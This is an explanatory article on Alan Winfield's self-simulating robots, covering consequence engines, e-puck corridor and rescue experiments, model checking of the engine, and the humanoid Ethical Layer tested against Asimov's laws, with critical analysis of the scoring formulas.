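# Alan Winfield's robots with internal models of themselves

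## How a robot can simulate itself before it acts

Some robots have, in their control system, a simulation that roboticists call an internal model. It contains a copy of the robot and of whatever the robot's sensors have detected nearby, including moving people and machines. The robot tries out its possible next actions in the simulation before it carries one out. Internal models appeal to those who want to put robots among people because a simulated collision hurts nobody.

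Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) introduces Alan Winfield as Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England and a co-founder of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He studies the science, engineering and ethics of cognitive robotics there, and has helped draft standards on ethical risk assessment and transparency.

In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) argued that internal models would make robots safer around people. He went further, arguing that safe autonomous robots, let alone ethical ones, "may not be achievable at all without mechanisms for self-awareness", and that an internal model is one such mechanism.

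Engineers normally make a robot safe by listing the hazards in advance and building in a safeguard against each, a method Winfield had worked on himself. They may be able to list every hazard in a factory cell, but probably not in a home or on a pavement. Winfield argues that a robot with an internal model doesn't need the list, because it works out the hazards on the spot from what it senses. He adds that this works only if the sensors can detect the hazard and the simulator can reproduce what happens when the robot meets it.

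### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the basic idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an animal carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and choose the best one before the situation arrives. He used "model" to mean something that works the way its object works, in the respects that matter at the time. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations so that the result tracks the water level. Craik also recognized that a model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Roboticists call this the reality gap, meaning the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real robot does.

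Winfield took his favourite picture of the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sorted creatures by how they generate and test ways of behaving. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, gives a clear summary. Darwinian creatures adapt only by mutation and natural selection, over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn within a lifetime by trial and error, which works as long as no error is fatal. Popperian creatures run the trial internally and throw out the bad options before they expose themselves to any of them. (Dennett has a further kind, the Gregorian, which borrows other individuals' discoveries through language and other social tools.)

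Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, calls his robot an artificial Popperian creature. The label fits how the robot chooses between possible actions, but it fits the rest of Dennett's tower of creature types less well. Winfield says every Popperian creature is also Skinnerian and Darwinian, yet the robot in the 2014 chapter neither evolves nor learns by trial and error. Godfrey-Smith asks how far real evolution, which branches, follows Dennett's tower at all, though the robot's engineering doesn't depend on the answer.

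The third root is a theory of thinking. Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, proposes that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment, and rests the proposal on three assumptions about the brain:

1. Simulated action. The brain areas that prepare a movement can become active much as they do before a real one, while the brain stops the activity short of the muscles.
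2. Simulated perception. Other parts of the brain can set off activity in the sensory cortex, so that imagining a sight is essentially the same kind of process as seeing it.
3. Anticipation. An action, real or simulated, can call up the perceptions that would probably follow from it. Those perceptions can prompt a further simulated action, and so on down a chain.

Hesslow cites much brain-imaging evidence for simulated action and simulated perception. For instance, pianists activate the same frontal and parietal areas when they imagine playing a piece as when they play it. He concedes that there is little direct evidence for anticipation, though there is plenty of indirect evidence. This matters for the robots because anticipation is the part of the theory they are closest to.

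They are not very close to it, all the same. Hesslow avoids the term "internal model" on purpose, and he insists that the brain simulates with the same machinery it uses to move and perceive, with no separate simulator. Winfield's robot has exactly such a separate simulator, with physics that programmers wrote. Nor does the 2014 chapter cite Hesslow or Craik. Hesslow came in when Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, designed an "Ethical Layer" for humanoid robots, and Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, cite him alongside Craik. The theory is best read as an inspiration that the programme acquired along the way. Its evidence about brains is no evidence about the robots. (The simulation theory of mind, on which people understand others by simulating them,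 is a different theory again, and Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, took it up later.)

Other people had already built robots that simulate themselves. When a reader of Winfield's blog asked whether chess computers do the same thing, he replied that he wasn't claiming to have the only artificial Popperian creature, or the first. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged, roughly starfish-shaped robot that worked out the shape of its own body and used it to find a way of walking. After damage, it learned its new shape and carried on. Its model covered only its body. Lipson's group later had a robot build a simulation of itself from scratch, after random "babbling" and, according to Columbia Engineering, about a day of intensive computing.

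A robot with a model of only its own body can't foresee a collision with something else. In *Use Your Illusion*, Vaughan and Zuluaga had a mobile robot rehearse its tasks in a simulation of both itself and its surroundings. They recommended this above all for tasks with a high risk of destroying the robot, since failing in simulation does not destroy it. Winfield credits them with perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to foresee unsafe actions and avoid them. In earlier work with Paul O'Dowd and Matthew Studley, Winfield had also put simulators into small wheeled robots. Each robot evolved new controllers in its own simulator and switched to a new one about once a minute. Those simulators were used to improve the controller, while the simulator in the 2014 design checks what the controller is about to do.

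### The architecture, step by step

Winfield's robots check possible actions with a system he calls a consequence engine. It simulates each possible next action, scores the predicted outcome and passes the result to the robot's controller, the program that normally runs the robot.

An object tracker first locates the robot and the walls, holes and other objects around it. It also estimates the speed and direction of anything that moves. The simulation starts from these data so that it matches the real scene at that moment.

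The simulation has a world model and a robot model. The world model contains the ground, the obstacles and hazards, the other moving agents, and enough physics to keep a heavy object rolling after a knock. The robot model contains the robot's body, sensors and motors. A copy of the real robot's controller drives this model, so the simulated robot reacts to a simulated wall as the real robot would react to a real one. This copy is the part of the design closest to Hesslow's idea that thinking and acting use the same mechanisms.

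The real controller then supplies a list of possible next actions, which the simulator tests in a loop. The simulator runs each action for a fixed stretch of simulated time, records where everything ended up and whether anything collided, and resets to the starting scene before running the next. An evaluator applies rules to the recorded outcomes, the simplest being that every collision is unsafe. After going through the whole list, the evaluator sends the permitted actions back to the controller, which chooses among them in its usual way.

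In Winfield's example, a robot has a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It can move ahead left, straight ahead or ahead right, or it can stand still. In simulation, the robot hits the wall after 5 cm if it moves ahead left and falls into the hole after 10 cm if it moves straight ahead. Moving ahead right gives it 20 cm of clear travel, and standing still is also safe. The evaluator returns these two safe actions. It doesn't need to choose between them, because the controller has the robot's destination and will almost certainly pick the action that brings the robot closer to it.

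The consequence engine therefore acts as a governor. It can block the controller's actions but doesn't replace the controller, and the robot can run without the engine. In Winfield's phrase, it "doesn't tell the robot what to do, it tells it what not to do". He argues from this that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe. Blum, Winfield and Hafner later relaxed the blocking. Their engine passes every action to the controller with a safety value, and the controller ordinarily chooses the action with the highest value, though it could in principle choose another.

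Control engineers have long used the term "internal model" for something else. Their model is usually a set of linear differential equations for the machine under control, along the lines of

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + d

where x is the state of the machine (say, the position and speed of an arm), u is the command it receives, A and B are fixed matrices, and d stands for disturbances from outside. Such a model helps an engineer design a controller that copes with reasonably well-defined uncertainties. The surroundings enter only through d. A pedestrian who swerves because the robot is coming towards her would be one more disturbance. In Winfield's simulator she is an object with a position and a velocity, and the robot's own action can change what happens to her.

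That extra reach takes computing time. Winfield cites ECCE-Robot, a humanoid built to imitate human anatomy, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that rate, simulating one second ahead for each of four actions would take sixteen seconds, and the pedestrian would be gone by then. The robot could save time by using a cruder simulation, which widens the reality gap, or by looking less far ahead, which may miss the hazard. Winfield suggests starting the loop only when the tracker detects something beginning to move nearby, and having the robot slow down while it computes. He leaves how detailed the simulation should be and how far ahead it should look as research questions.

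### The robot, the human and the hole

A safe-or-unsafe rating can't rank the options when all of them are unsafe, so Winfield scores each one by its degree of danger. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probable fall into a hole. He then gives the evaluator a second score, for what happens to the human, which turns a safety device into something like an ethical one.

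In his example, a person is walking towards a hole, and a nearby robot can take the same four actions as before. The simulator predicts the following.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

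Winfield's rule puts the person's safety before the robot's. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the evaluator returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it returns the action or actions with the lowest danger to the person. A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still, and the person would fall.

Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the second branch applies, and the evaluator returns only the action with the lowest score, ahead right. The robot drives into her, at some risk to itself, because a low-speed bump is the least harmful outcome for her.

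The rule has some odd consequences. It gives the human absolute priority. If one action scored 3 for her and 10 for the robot, and another scored 4 for her and 0 for the robot, the robot would go into the hole to lower her score by one point. If two actions are equally good for her, the rule returns both, even when one of them wrecks the robot. If she will fall whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. The rule also ignores probability. Winfield writes that the robot "might" reach her before she falls, yet the table scores the collision simply as 4. And a governor that vetoes three of four actions in effect orders the fourth, which is a little awkward to reconcile with the idea that it only rules actions out.

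Winfield compares the result with the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The rule's first branch, in which the robot keeps itself safe when the human's fate doesn't depend on it, matches the Third Law. The second branch matches the First, including the part about inaction, which rules out standing still. The rule doesn't cover orders, so the Second Law has no counterpart.

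The two halves of the First Law conflict in this example, because the robot can save the person only by hitting her. Winfield's danger scores rank the two halves, which Asimov's wording doesn't do, and somebody has to choose those scores. Winfield sees this approach as a possible route to a "minimally ethical" robot, but he doesn't suggest that an ethicist would call this one ethical.

### What "minimally self-aware" means

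Winfield splits self-awareness into two parts. A robot with a model of itself has the "self" in a fairly straightforward sense. Awareness is harder to justify, because it depends on what the robot does with the model and must show in its behaviour. The robot must respond suitably to situations that nobody programmed it for and that it has neither learned nor evolved to handle. Its response must also be based on what it perceives and on the predicted consequences of its own and others' actions. Winfield argues that a robot that tests what-if questions and changes what it does based on the results meets this standard, and so deserves to be called minimally self-aware.

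Winfield says the robot would fail the mirror test, which asks whether an animal recognises its own reflection, and that it could not reflect on itself and would have no sentience. Some theories of consciousness give a self-model a central place, but Winfield is sure that consciousness would take far richer processes than the robot's. Lipson makes similarly limited claims about his own machines. SciTechDaily quotes him calling self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and "trivial compared to that of humans".

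This definition makes self-awareness nearly another name for the mechanism, so the chapter's boldest claim is reduced to this: a robot in an unpredictable place can't be safe unless it can predict what its actions will lead to. That is easier to believe, but the two hole examples don't establish it. A designer who had thought of people and holes could write a fixed rule, "get between them", and a robot with no model of itself would make the same rescue. The argument for a self-model has to depend on hazards no designer thought of, and the chapter offers a design for handling those but no trials. The first trials were already under way by then. Between January and June 2014, Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting from the Humboldt University of Berlin, got a consequence engine running on a small wheeled robot in Winfield's laboratory.

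## Tests with small wheeled robots: avoiding collisions and rescuing others

Blum and Winfield used e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching. An e-puck moves at up to about 10 cm per second, and its infrared sensors detect obstacles only a few centimetres away. It can't detect where another robot is heading, so cameras around the arena tracked reflective markers on top of the robots. This motion-capture system broadcast every robot's position 15 times a second.

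The consequence engine and its simulator, an open-source program called Stage, also ran outside the robot, on a laptop that sent instructions to the e-puck over WiFi. The internal model was therefore part of the robot's control system without being housed in its body. In principle the robot could run everything onboard, using a camera instead of motion capture, but the image processing would then take computing power away from the simulator.

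Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine updated its predictions every half-second. The engine could therefore simulate about 300 seconds of movement per update, enough to try 30 actions for 10 seconds each. An e-puck at full speed covers a metre in 10 seconds, which gives it a chance to get out of the way. ECCE-Robot's simulation ran at a quarter of real-time speed, so it would have covered only an eighth of a second per update. Much of Stage's advantage presumably comes from having to simulate only simple robots on a flat floor.

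### Crossing a busy corridor

In the corridor experiment in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, an e-puck with a consequence engine had to travel 2 m down a corridor 1 m wide. Five other e-pucks in its way served as proxy humans, or stand-ins for people. They drove straight ahead and turned aside only when their infrared sensors detected something. Blum, Winfield and Hafner compare them to pedestrians absorbed in their smartphones.

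Each possible action was to drive to a point on a grid, and points nearer the far end of the corridor had higher values. If the engine predicted that an action would bring the robot within 22 cm of another robot, it typically subtracted 100 times the grid's highest value from that action's value. The robot then took the action with the highest resulting value, so it avoided dangerous actions whenever a safe one was available.

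For comparison, the same robot made the trip without the engine, heading straight for the goal at full speed and relying on infrared. The experimenters did 54 real runs with the engine and 54 without it, using the same starting positions for both. They also did 88 runs of each kind with every robot simulated.

| Mean per run | Real, no engine | Real, engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, engine |
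|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

The real robot took 61% longer with the engine and drove 37% further. The same number of seconds is a smaller percentage of a longer run, but the drop is just as clear in seconds, from about five per run to well under one.

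Winfield has since rounded the robot's time in danger down to zero. In his 2018 paper on theory of mind, he writes that the likelihood of a proxy human entering the safety radius "falls to zero", and his Robohub summary, also called *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, gives a "mean value of zero". The mean for the real robots was 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so probably many runs had no intrusion and a few had much more than 2%.

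The comparison also favours the engine. The robot without it had no access to the motion-capture data and could sense only a few centimetres. It avoided collisions, but the experimenters scored it on keeping 22 cm away, which was farther than it could sense. A robot that received the same tracking data and steered away from anything nearby would have been harder to beat, though nobody tested one. The experiment shows that tracking and simulation together work better than very short-range sensing, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from simulation.

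The engine also had an exact copy of the program that drove the other five robots, but no such program exists for people. Blum, Winfield and Hafner answer that simple rules can reproduce how crowds move on pavements or in a panic, so simple proxies for people are a reasonable place to start.

### The reality gap, and how far ahead to look

The difference between 0.3% and 2.0% in the table gives some idea of the reality gap's effect. In the all-simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the predictions and the events, so the two matched closely. To measure the gap directly, the experimenters let six real e-pucks drive for 489 seconds and compared their paths with the predictions. The error was larger for predictions further into the future. Most of it seems to have come from a calibration fault that rotated the tracking system's coordinates by about 3°.

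Simulated robots in Stage sometimes got stuck on walls, which spoiled 10–20% of the all-simulated runs with the engine, and the experimenters discarded those runs. On the real robots, the engine kept errors small by replacing its predictions twice a second, starting each time from updated positions. Its forecasts therefore improved as two robots came closer together.

Looking further ahead can make predictions less useful, even with a perfect simulator. Over several minutes, almost any path down a crowded corridor will bring another robot within 22 cm. Every action then counts as dangerous, and a robot that rejects dangerous actions can't move. Under the corridor experiment's scoring, equal penalties would cancel out, and the robot would drive as if it had no engine. One remedy is to give later dangers less weight. The experimenters instead varied the look-ahead for each action between 7.5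 and 15 seconds, lengthening it after a safe prediction and shortening it after a dangerous one. The engine also ignored robots and destinations outside an "attention area" around the robot, which cut the work to about nine simulations per update.

The robot still couldn't plan a sequence of moves. Each simulation used a single action from start to end, although the real robot could switch actions after half a second. Testing every combination of switches would mean searching a tree that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the experimenters left that problem open.

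Winfield reports a "pedestrian" experiment in which two e-pucks, both with engines, approached each other head-on. Each used a straight-line model, which predicted that the other would keep its speed and direction. In four of five runs they passed without trouble, usually because one turned first. In the fifth, both turned at once into each other's path, and they got past only after the kind of dance that strangers do on a pavement. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the cause is clear. A straight-line model wrongly predicts the movements of anyone who tries to get out of the way, as most pedestrians do.

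### Rescuing a robot from a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested the example of the person and the hole with e-puck robots. The hole was a 60 cm square marked out in software. One e-puck, the rescuer, had a consequence engine and the hole's location. Another, the proxy human, drove straight towards the hole at about 7 cm per second and could not detect it.

When the rescuer was alone in the arena, it went around the hole on every run. With a proxy human present, it started towards its own goal but left its path once the simulation showed the proxy human falling into the hole. It crossed in front of the proxy human and then continued to the goal. It succeeded on every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

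The rescuer turned the proxy human away from the hole without pushing it, by driving close enough to trigger its obstacle avoidance. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, points out that the danger score of 4 for a collision really stood for this avoidance, "so no collision at all". The rescue therefore relied on behaviour that the experimenters had programmed into the proxy human, whereas a person might step round the robot and walk into the hole anyway.

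The next test used two proxy humans, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The rescuer saved neither proxy human in 14 runs, one in 16 and both in 3.

In the 14 failures, the rescuer saved neither proxy human, although Winfield says there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed it starting towards one and almost at once turning towards the other. The engine makes a fresh choice every half-second and keeps no record of the last one, so its scores don't account for the time lost by turning back. The successes depended a good deal on luck. No two runs began in exactly the same way, and when the engine happened to detect one danger clearly before the other, the rescuer could save the first proxy human before the second danger interfered.

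Winfield, Blum and Liu chose not to program a rule for whom to save, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a fair position, but making the robot stick with a choice looks like ordinary engineering. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already dealt with this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and keeps to it. A few lines of code to do the same would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs, which suggests that the failures had more to do with the robot not remembering its choice than with the difficulty of moral dilemmas.

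### Checking every case on a grid

Thirty-three runs are only a sample of what a robot might do. A more thorough method is model checking, in which one program goes through every possible run of another and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied it to a consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

They first had to rebuild the engine in a language that their model checker could read. The new version adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes separately for humans and for robots:

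S_h(a) = sum of f(o) over every outcome o that action a has for actors of type h

Here f is the severity of an outcome, as in Winfield's danger scores. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for robots. The 2014 rule lacked the second step, so it could let the robot wreck itself even when this made no human safer.

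Model checking of this kind needs a finite number of situations, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the arena with a 5×5 grid that had the hole in its central square. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove the weaker property that a human never falls in if the robot has registered that this human is in danger and that there is a safe path to them.

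The dilemma never arose in this test, so the result doesn't show that the robot could solve it. Whenever both humans moved at once, the hole happened to block the way to the second, so the robot never had to choose between two humans it could reach. A further calculation put the second human's chance of falling at 0.71875 and the first's at zero. The difference comes from the robot's first move, which always took it to the same far corner. This result doesn't apply to the e-puck trials, where the robots moved continuously and the proxy humans never paused.

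The more useful check left out the grid. The model checker gave the engine four abstract actions and tried every combination of four outcomes for each: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. In all 65,536 cases, the engine chose an action that ended with the human in the hole only if every other action did too. It chose one that ended with the robot in the hole only if every alternative either did the same or harmed the human.

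So the engine's priorities are what its designers intended, provided its predictions are right, which the proof assumes. The proof applies to the rebuilt engine, not to the Python program the e-pucks ran, which added up weighted scores. It also covers only one choice at a time, so a dithering robot would pass, because each of its choices follows the rule even though the sequence doesn't work. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their engine can't recognise when an action harmless in itself will leave only bad options afterwards.

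They also assumed that somebody else had already settled the ethical priorities. More recent work addresses this. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) describes a tutorial in Manchester on 2 November 2026, attached to the third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, which Louise Dennis chairs. Radu Calinescu of the University of York presented SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms), a framework for turning what people expect of an autonomous system into precise rules that engineers can check. The field started small and is growing. Dennis recalls about five people at the first workshop, and in 2025 Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world.

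### Can the engine make a robot less safe?

Winfield claims that adding an engine can't make a robot less safe, which would, if true, be a more general reason to trust the engine. In the 2014 chapter, he defends the claim by considering the engine's two possible errors. If the engine blocks a safe action, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be. If it passes an unsafe action, the robot does what it would have done without the engine. Either way, the robot is no less safe than before, even if its controller was already safe.

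The argument fails when both errors happen together. For example, the robot with a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead might have a controller that would go right, which is safe. If a sensor glitch shows an obstacle on the right that isn't there, the engine blocks that action. If the tracker also misses the hole, the engine allows the robot to go straight ahead. When that is the controller's next preference, the robot falls into a hole it would have avoided without the engine.

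A little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose the engine wrongly blocks a safe action with probability p and wrongly passes an unsafe one with probability q, independently, and that the robot can safely stop if the engine blocks everything. Let u be the share of situations in which the controller's first choice is unsafe and its second is safe, and s the share in which it is the other way round. The engine prevents harm in u(1 − q) of situations and causes it in spq. It makes the robot safer on balance only if

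u(1 − q) > spq

If we use the invented values p = q = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the engine prevents harm in 4.5% of situations and causes it in 0.5% when the controller is poor (u = 0.05). When the controller is very good (u = 0.001), the engine prevents harm in only 0.09% of situations and still causes it in 0.5%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a controller that is already safe, which is the case Winfield had in mind.

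Even a single error can do damage where stopping isn't safe, such as on a level crossing. If the engine wrongly blocks the only good action and correctly rejects the rest, the robot has to stand still or take the "least unsafe" of the bad actions.

Besides blocking actions, the e-pucks' engines in the rescue trials added a strong pull towards any robot in danger. Winfield and colleagues say this wasn't strictly necessary but greatly improved the rescuer's reaction time. With this pull, a false alarm can send the robot across the path of someone who was in no danger, which it would never have done on its own. By 2018 Winfield was describing the engine as able to "recommend new robot actions" as well as rule them out, and the 2014 argument doesn't cover such an engine. The corridor results are better evidence for the engine than that argument is. They show that the robot was much safer on average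 in one corridor with very good tracking.

### Robots that learn their own simulation

Programmers wrote everything in the e-pucks' simulator by hand, including its model of the arena. If someone had moved a wall or bent a wheel, the simulator would have kept modelling the old arena and the undamaged robot.

Other groups have had robots learn the model instead. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera to film a robot arm with four joints as it moved through its range. They collected 12,000 small images and kept 2,000 for testing. A neural network learned from the images to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any setting of its joints. The model takes up 333 kilobytes. The arm used it to trace a spiral and to reach a target without hitting the obstacles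 in between, and nobody had to give it the equations for its geometry.

The experimenters then replaced one part of the arm with a bent one. The camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, which revealed the damage, and retraining the model on new images made its predictions match again. MIT researchers did something similar with a robot hand that contains no sensors. According to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, their system learns through vision alone how a robot's body responds to commands, then needs only a single camera to control the robot.

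These robots simulate themselves better than Winfield's do, but they do little to simulate anything else. Hu and colleagues gave their arm the position and size of every obstacle in advance, and only the arm moved. The corridor robot had to predict the movements of five other robots, which bounced off the walls, one another and the corridor robot. Blum, Winfield and Hafner wanted to replace their hand-built models with learned ones, but judged in 2018 that no learned model could match Stage's detail and precision. A robot could in principle combine a learned model of its body with a simulator for everything else.

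It would also have to work out which moving body in view is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses this problem by matching the robot's sense of its own joint positions with what it sees. The e-pucks did not have this problem because each one carried its own pattern of reflective markers.

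## The Ethical Layer on humanoid robots

E-pucks can't speak or gesture, so they are a poor choice for studying how robots and people interact. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, reported a switch to the NAO, a humanoid about 60 cm tall that can speak and gesture. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so his colleague Dieter Vanderelst had to rebuild the consequence engine from scratch. He and Winfield called the new version the Ethical Layer, and it scores predicted outcomes by ethical rules.

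### Why simulate, and why add a layer

Most earlier designs for ethical robots relied on logic. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons. The governor turns evidence about a situation into logical statements, checks these against prohibitions and obligations, and blocks any attack that violates them. Vanderelst and Winfield liken such designs to "Good Old-Fashioned AI", which tried to build intelligence out of abstract symbols. They cite evidence that human minds don't work that way, and prefer Hesslow's simulation theory of cognition.

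They also wanted a consequentialist robot, which judges actions by their results, and a simulator predicts results. This more practical reason is the better one, because a robot doesn't need to think like a person to protect one.

Most robot controllers fit a three-layer scheme. The top layer sets goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle layer breaks a goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the bottom layer turns tasks into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth layer, which checks the actions the other three generate before the robot carries them out. They made this layer separate for engineering reasons, and concede that people probably make ethical decisions with the same machinery as any other decision.

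*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint about the same four experiments, gives five reasons for a separate ethical layer. Engineers can standardise the layer across robots and verify it on its own. It can stop a bad action at the last moment. Users can change its rules to suit the setting, and its data can help explain what the robot did.

### How the robot scores its options

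The experimenters put two NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. One had the Ethical Layer, and the other served as a proxy human. Two small tables, A and B, marked the places they could walk to, and the experimenters declared one table dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked both robots. The ethical robot walked at up to 8 cm per second and the proxy human at 3 cm per second, which made interception easier.

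About once a second, the ethical robot went through four steps:

1. It guessed where the human was going. The proxy human turned its head towards its destination, and the robot picked the table closest to the direction of its gaze.
2. It listed up to five places it could walk to itself: the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the human's predicted path. It dropped any point that it couldn't reach before the human. If the human was standing still, it considered only the tables.
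3. It predicted what would happen if it went to each place, assuming that both walked in straight lines. If they came within 0.5 m of each other, it predicted that both would stop, because both had collision avoidance.
4. It scored each predicted outcome.

The score starts with a safety value for each of them:

I = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance from the dangerous table, in metres. I is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and report that other values give similar results.

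An obedience term, O, is +1 if the action carries out the human's order, −1 if it disregards the order, and 0 if there was no order. The desirability D of an action is then

D = I(robot) + 0.75 × O, if I(human) is above 0.75

D = I(human), otherwise

A value above 0.75 means the human ends up more than about 36 cm from the danger. The robot considers its own safety and its orders only when the human is safe by this standard. The layer imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that noise in the scores doesn't make the robot keep switching between actions.

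Even within the experiment, the danger was partly fictional, because collision avoidance stopped the real robots half a metre from the tables, a safe distance under the formula. The simulation did not include collision avoidance, so the simulated robots walked all the way to the tables.

### Four tests of Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws as the rules for their tests and designed one experiment for each priority among the laws. They report five trials of each experiment.

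| Experiment | Set-up | What the robot did | Priority tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Robot starts towards the dangerous table; human stands still | Went to the safe table | Third Law, when nothing overrides it |
| 2. Obedience | Same, but the human orders the robot to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table | Second over Third |
| 3. Human safety | Human walks to the dangerous table; robot starts towards the safe one | Blocked the human, then went to the safe table | First over Third |
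| 4. Human safety against an order | Same, but the human has ordered the robot to the safe table | Blocked the human, then carried out the order | First over Second |

The preprint adds a check on experiment 4, in which the human walked towards a safe table and the robot was ordered to a dangerous destination. The robot didn't interfere and went where it was told.

The formula accounts for the first two results. In experiment 1, the safe table scores about 1.0 and the dangerous one 0.08. In experiment 2, obeying scores 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83, and disobeying scores 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25.

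It doesn't account for experiment 4. If the robot obeys, the human reaches the dangerous table, so obeying scores 0.08. Blocking the human breaks the order, so it scores I(robot) − 0.75, which can't exceed 0.25. The rescue therefore leads by at most 0.17, less than the required 0.2. By the published rule, the layer should not step in, and the robot should keep walking to its ordered table while the human walks into danger. (Subtracting the 0.75 instead of using it as a weight makes things worse, because the rescue then scores below zero.)

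Removing the margin wouldn't be enough to fix this. If the human were heading for a spot 25 cm from the danger, obeying would score 0.5 and a rescue still at most 0.25, so the formula would rank obedience above the human's safety, reversing Asimov's order. The margin also causes a problem in experiment 3. If two blocking points each leave the robot more than 40 cm from the danger, their scores differ by less than 0.2, so neither beats the other by the required margin.

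The preprint uses a different rule, which works. If the human has given an order or is in danger, the score counts only the human's safety. Otherwise it adds the robot's safety to the human's. The layer intervenes when the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2. In experiment 4, blocking the human scores above 0.75 and obeying scores 0.08, so the layer intervenes. In experiment 2, both options score the same, so it doesn't override the order.

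The robots probably ran the preprint's rule or something close to it, and the journal paper's later formula misdescribes that rule. The error doesn't affect the reported behaviour, but a robot rebuilt from the journal paper would follow orders while a person comes to harm.

Even with the right formula, five trials in one arena show that the layer can work, but not how often it would fail. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, checking whether the robot's ethical sense was correct takes careful, expensive experiments.

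### Two humans in danger

For the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield also sent two proxy humans towards two dangerous tables at different speeds. They thought a reasonable robot would first save the one closest to danger and then try to save the other. Their robot went to the slower human every time, which they write "was not foreseen by us". The layer adds up the two humans' safety after a single action, and the total is higher when the robot goes to the slower human because it can stop that human further from the danger. The layer can't plan a second rescue.

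Their answer is formal verification, such as model checking. That should help, but a verifier only checks the properties people give it. Someone would first have had to think to specify that the robot should go to the more urgent case.

Winfield reports five more NAO trials, in which the robot started midway between two humans in equal danger. In three, it set off to save one human and then turned to the other, as the e-pucks had done. He calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The preprint's margin couldn't have prevented this, because it compares the best option with the worst, and the two rescues were nearly equal in value.

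### How much comes from the theory of cognition

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that they built their simulator in an "ad hoc" way. They say roboticists have to improvise because cognitive science hasn't worked out how brains compute their simulations. They also argue that the simulator meets the requirements for "functional imagination", a term from Marques and Holland, who study robots that try out actions internally. The simulator represents situations that haven't happened, tries several actions and evaluates the results.

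The claim to a very simple kind of imagination is fair, but the robot is no closer to Hesslow's theory than the e-pucks were. The NAO's simulator is still a separate program, and it only extends two straight lines and checks whether they come within half a metre of each other. Winfield later classed such straight-line models of others as a "theory" of how they move rather than a simulation of them.

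The preprint describes essentially the same robot without the theory, so removing the theory would not change the robot's behaviour. It presents simulation as one of two ways to predict an outcome. The other is association, which uses stored or learned links between actions and results, as in a neural network that Hesslow helped to build.

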